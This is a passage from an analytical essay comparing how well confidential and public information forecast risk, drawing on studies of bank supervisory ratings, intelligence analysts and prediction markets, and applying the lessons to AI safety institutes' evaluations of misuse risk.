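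Outsiders cannot see the ratings, but they can read the accounts that every bank files each quarter. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, used seven figures from those accounts to build a model of bank failure. The figures were equity, seriously overdue loans, loans that no longer earned interest, foreclosed property, net income, investment securities and large certificates of deposit, each as a share of the bank's assets. The model has the form:

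P(failure) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇)

Each x is one of the seven figures, each b is a weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Cole and Gunther estimated the weights from accounts for the end of 1985 and failures between April 1986 and March 1988. They then applied those weights to the accounts for the end of 1987 to predict failures from April 1988 to March 1990, none of which had been used to estimate the weights.

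### How fast a rating ages

Cole and Gunther had ratings for 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed in those two years. They ranked the banks from worst to best by rating, breaking ties by the average of the five component scores, and then again by the model's prediction. For each ranking they counted how many of the failed banks were in the worst 10%, where a random ranking would put 10% of them.

| Date of the accounts behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the public model |
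|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings were slightly better than the model, but their advantage disappeared once the sample included ratings three quarters old. Across all the banks, the model caught about 34 more failures than the ratings did. In their 1998 journal article, *Predicting Bank Failures*, Cole and Gunther again found that the model was more accurate overall and that ratings became noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter after examiners assigned them.

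The last row probably exaggerates the effect of age. Supervisors examine troubled banks more often, so a bank with a very old rating had probably once looked healthy, and that group would have had few bad ratings to sort by. The comparison is also a little unfair to the examiners, because they designed the ratings to describe a bank's condition and hope to rescue the banks they rate 5.

A simple model shows what determines a rating's shelf life. Suppose the examiners' estimate begins with an error variance of σ², and changes at the bank add v to it every quarter. The public estimate, which outsiders renew each quarter, has a larger but constant error variance of τ². The inside estimate is more accurate for this many quarters:

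t = (τ² − σ²) ÷ v

With invented values of 1 for σ², 4 for τ² and 1.5 for v, the examiners' advantage lasts two quarters. Faster change or better public data shortens it.

The public model also depended on the examiners, because when they find hidden losses, they make the bank record them, and the losses then appear in its public accounts. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards after an examination. Cole and Gunther's results therefore do not show that outsiders could have predicted failures equally well if nobody had examined the banks.

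### Short and long forecasts

Correia and colleagues had confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023, covering about 10,000 banks, of which around 550 failed. In conference slides with the same title, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) compared how well ratings and public accounts predicted failure at two horizons. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen failing bank as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, in data not used to fit the model, where random guessing would score 0.50.

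| Information used | Failure within a year | Failure in four to five years |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential ratings | 0.960 | 0.656 |
| Public accounts | 0.936 | 0.778 |
| Both | 0.957 | 0.790 |

Examiners' ratings predict trouble at banks slightly better than public data over one year and much worse over four or five. Fast growth in lending is an early sign of trouble that outsiders can see in the accounts, whereas examiners tend to lower a rating after the losses have begun. Combining the ratings with public data hardly improved on the better of the two at either horizon.

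The ratings succeeded over one year partly because examinations had become more frequent. Since 1991, the law has required supervisors to visit banks regularly. Banks in their last year before failure had an examination every 177 days on average, so their ratings were usually recent.

Supervisors also influence the outcome they are predicting. They usually decide when a failing bank closes, so their forecast of a closure is partly a forecast of their own decision. Correia and colleagues studied banks that alternated between state examiners and stricter federal ones. Which examiner a bank had early in the 2008 financial crisis was largely a matter of chance. They found that stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, when the average chance was 3.4%.

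### What supervisors and markets know first

Investors provide another outside estimate, through the prices of a bank's shares and bonds. Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, compared these estimates with confidential government assessments of large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks). The data covered 1989 to 1992, according to a library record of the article. They tested whether each group's assessment helped forecast changes in the others', and which group best predicted a company's later performance.

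Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had some information that would have helped the other. The assessments of supervisors and the stock market were much less closely related. Supervisors generally predicted a company's later performance less accurately than the bond or stock market did, unless they had recently inspected the company. Berger and colleagues put this more strongly in the 1998 working paper, where they wrote that supervisors were "much less accurate overall".

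They suggest that the groups' different incentives explain part of the result. Supervisors and bondholders worry mainly about whether a bank can pay its debts, while shareholders also care about how much profit it will make. If so, the stock market may have predicted performance better because performance was closer to what its investors were trying to predict.

The choice of outcome can also favor supervisors' data. *Using Securities Market Information for Bank Supervisory Monitoring* reports that adding share and bond prices to a supervisory model barely improved its forecasts, but the model was forecasting supervisors' own ratings.

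### How accurate intelligence analysts are

The most detailed evidence on intelligence comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts but left the numbers out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later judged whether each event had happened.

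A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074, and 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning that their forecasts tended to be too close to 50%. They were most cautious on the questions that mattered most to policymakers.

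The analysts chose their own questions, which may have been easy. One forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months, and most such forecasts will turn out well. Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out vague forecasts and those with unclear outcomes, but when they added them back with middling values, the score rose only to between 0.09 and 0.10. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". It found similar accuracy and no support for the idea that easy topics mainly explained it.

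Neither result shows what secret information contributed, because nobody without it answered the same questions. Mandel and Barnes compare their analysts with the political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, and those of Tetlock's best experts about 20%. But the two groups had different questions and incentives. Tetlock's experts knew that he would report their results anonymously, while an analyst must defend each forecast to a manager and may have colleagues to correct it. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability may explain much of the analysts' better performance.

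### Tournaments and prediction markets

In the 2010s, the US intelligence community paid for large public forecasting tournaments. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers one in which 743 participants without classified information made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some participants were consistently more accurate than others. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did training in probability and working in a team that discussed its reasoning.

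The study of these tournaments supports the claim that people with the same public information differ greatly in how well they use it. People often cite the tournaments as proof that amateurs can beat analysts who read secret reports, which is a broader claim than the study supports. A fair test of the value of secret reports would have amateurs and analysts answer the same questions on the same days, with the same training and the same method of combining their answers.

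Stastny and Lehner (2018) came closer to such a test, but they mainly compared two methods: a prediction market inside the intelligence community and ordinary intelligence reports. In the market, staff bet on future events, and the prices served as probabilities. The reports did not state a probability for each question, so readers had to work out what probability the text implied. The market was more accurate than these inferred probabilities.

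A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, argues that the method was unreliable. The readers had also given their own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's before they read the reports and marginally more accurate afterwards. Their estimates of what a report implied closely followed their personal opinions. The reports may therefore have contained useful information that was lost when the readers converted words into numbers.

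The way researchers combine forecasts can also hide the value of information. Suppose each outsider's estimate has an error of 20 percentage points that is independent of everyone else's, plus an error of 5 points that they all share. Averaging n outsiders gives a typical error of:

√(5² + 20² ÷ n)

One outsider's estimate has a typical error of about 21 points, but the average of 25 outsiders' estimates has a typical error of about 6. That average would beat a single insider whose error is 10 points, although each outsider knows much less. Comparing a crowd of outsiders with one official report therefore shows how much averaging reduces error, but gives little evidence of how much secret information helps.

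### What carries over to AI testing

Inside information about AI also ages quickly. A particular version of a model keeps the same weights, unlike a bank, which changes after its examination, so a careful test of that version stays valid for the conditions tested. But the test becomes less useful for estimating risk as developers release stronger models, attackers write better agent software and people find ways past the safeguards. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the best model's cyber time horizon grows about 2.4-fold in six months, roughly the period after which a bank rating lost its advantage. AISI's extrapolations fell behind actual progress almost as quickly.

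This gives institutes a reason to retest important models and date every estimate. It also limits how much a few weeks of early access can improve a forecast several years ahead. Public information about computing costs, developers' spending and past growth might be more useful for such forecasts, as lending growth was for banks, but nobody has tested this for AI misuse.

Bank examiners' findings feed into public accounts, and AISI's scores similarly feed into Epoch AI's public cyber index. If institutes stopped publishing, models based on public data might get worse even if their methods stayed the same.

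Better methods can improve an estimate without any new information. Mandel and Barnes made the Canadian forecasts more extreme with this formula:

new forecast = fᵃ ÷ (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

When the adjustment's parameter a is 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes about 92%. A version that used only the analysts' original scale cut the typical gap between their forecasts and the actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the adjustment before studying their own errors. An AI institute could begin by asking its testers to give probabilities privately before each test, then averaging them and keeping the scores.

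### Scoring estimates of rare events

Enough banks fail in a crisis for researchers to compare methods, but at other times there are sometimes too few failures. Cole and Gunther estimated that a model like theirs needs 50 to 100 failures to forecast accurately. Only 11 American banks failed in 1994, and Cole and Gunther could not meaningfully analyze the years after 1992.

Catastrophic AI misuse is a far harder case. Take the two annual probabilities of a human-caused epidemic from the biosecurity survey described earlier, 0.3% and 1.5%. The chance of ten years without one is 97% if the lower figure is right and 86% if the higher one is. A quiet decade therefore favours the lower figure by only about 1.13 to 1. After n quiet years the ratio is:

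(0.997 ÷ 0.985)ⁿ

Reaching 20 to 1 would take almost 250 years, and AI would change long before then. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one, but investigators would still have to establish whether AI had made any difference.

Institutes and outsiders can score forecasts of more frequent events instead. They could predict how many ransomware attacks the police will record next year, when an open-weight model will match a given cyber score, or how many novices will complete a laboratory task. If both sides wrote down their probabilities in advance, comparing their scores on a few dozen questions would begin to show whether confidential access helped. Institutes could keep their forecasts sealed until publishing them no longer posed a risk.

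A good record of predicting common events may be weak evidence of how well a method predicts rare ones. Bank ratings predicted most failures well because most failing banks lost money on loans over several years. In the study by Correia and colleagues, banks rated 1 or 2 had almost no chance of failing within three years, but Silicon Valley Bank was rated 2 when it collapsed in March 2023.
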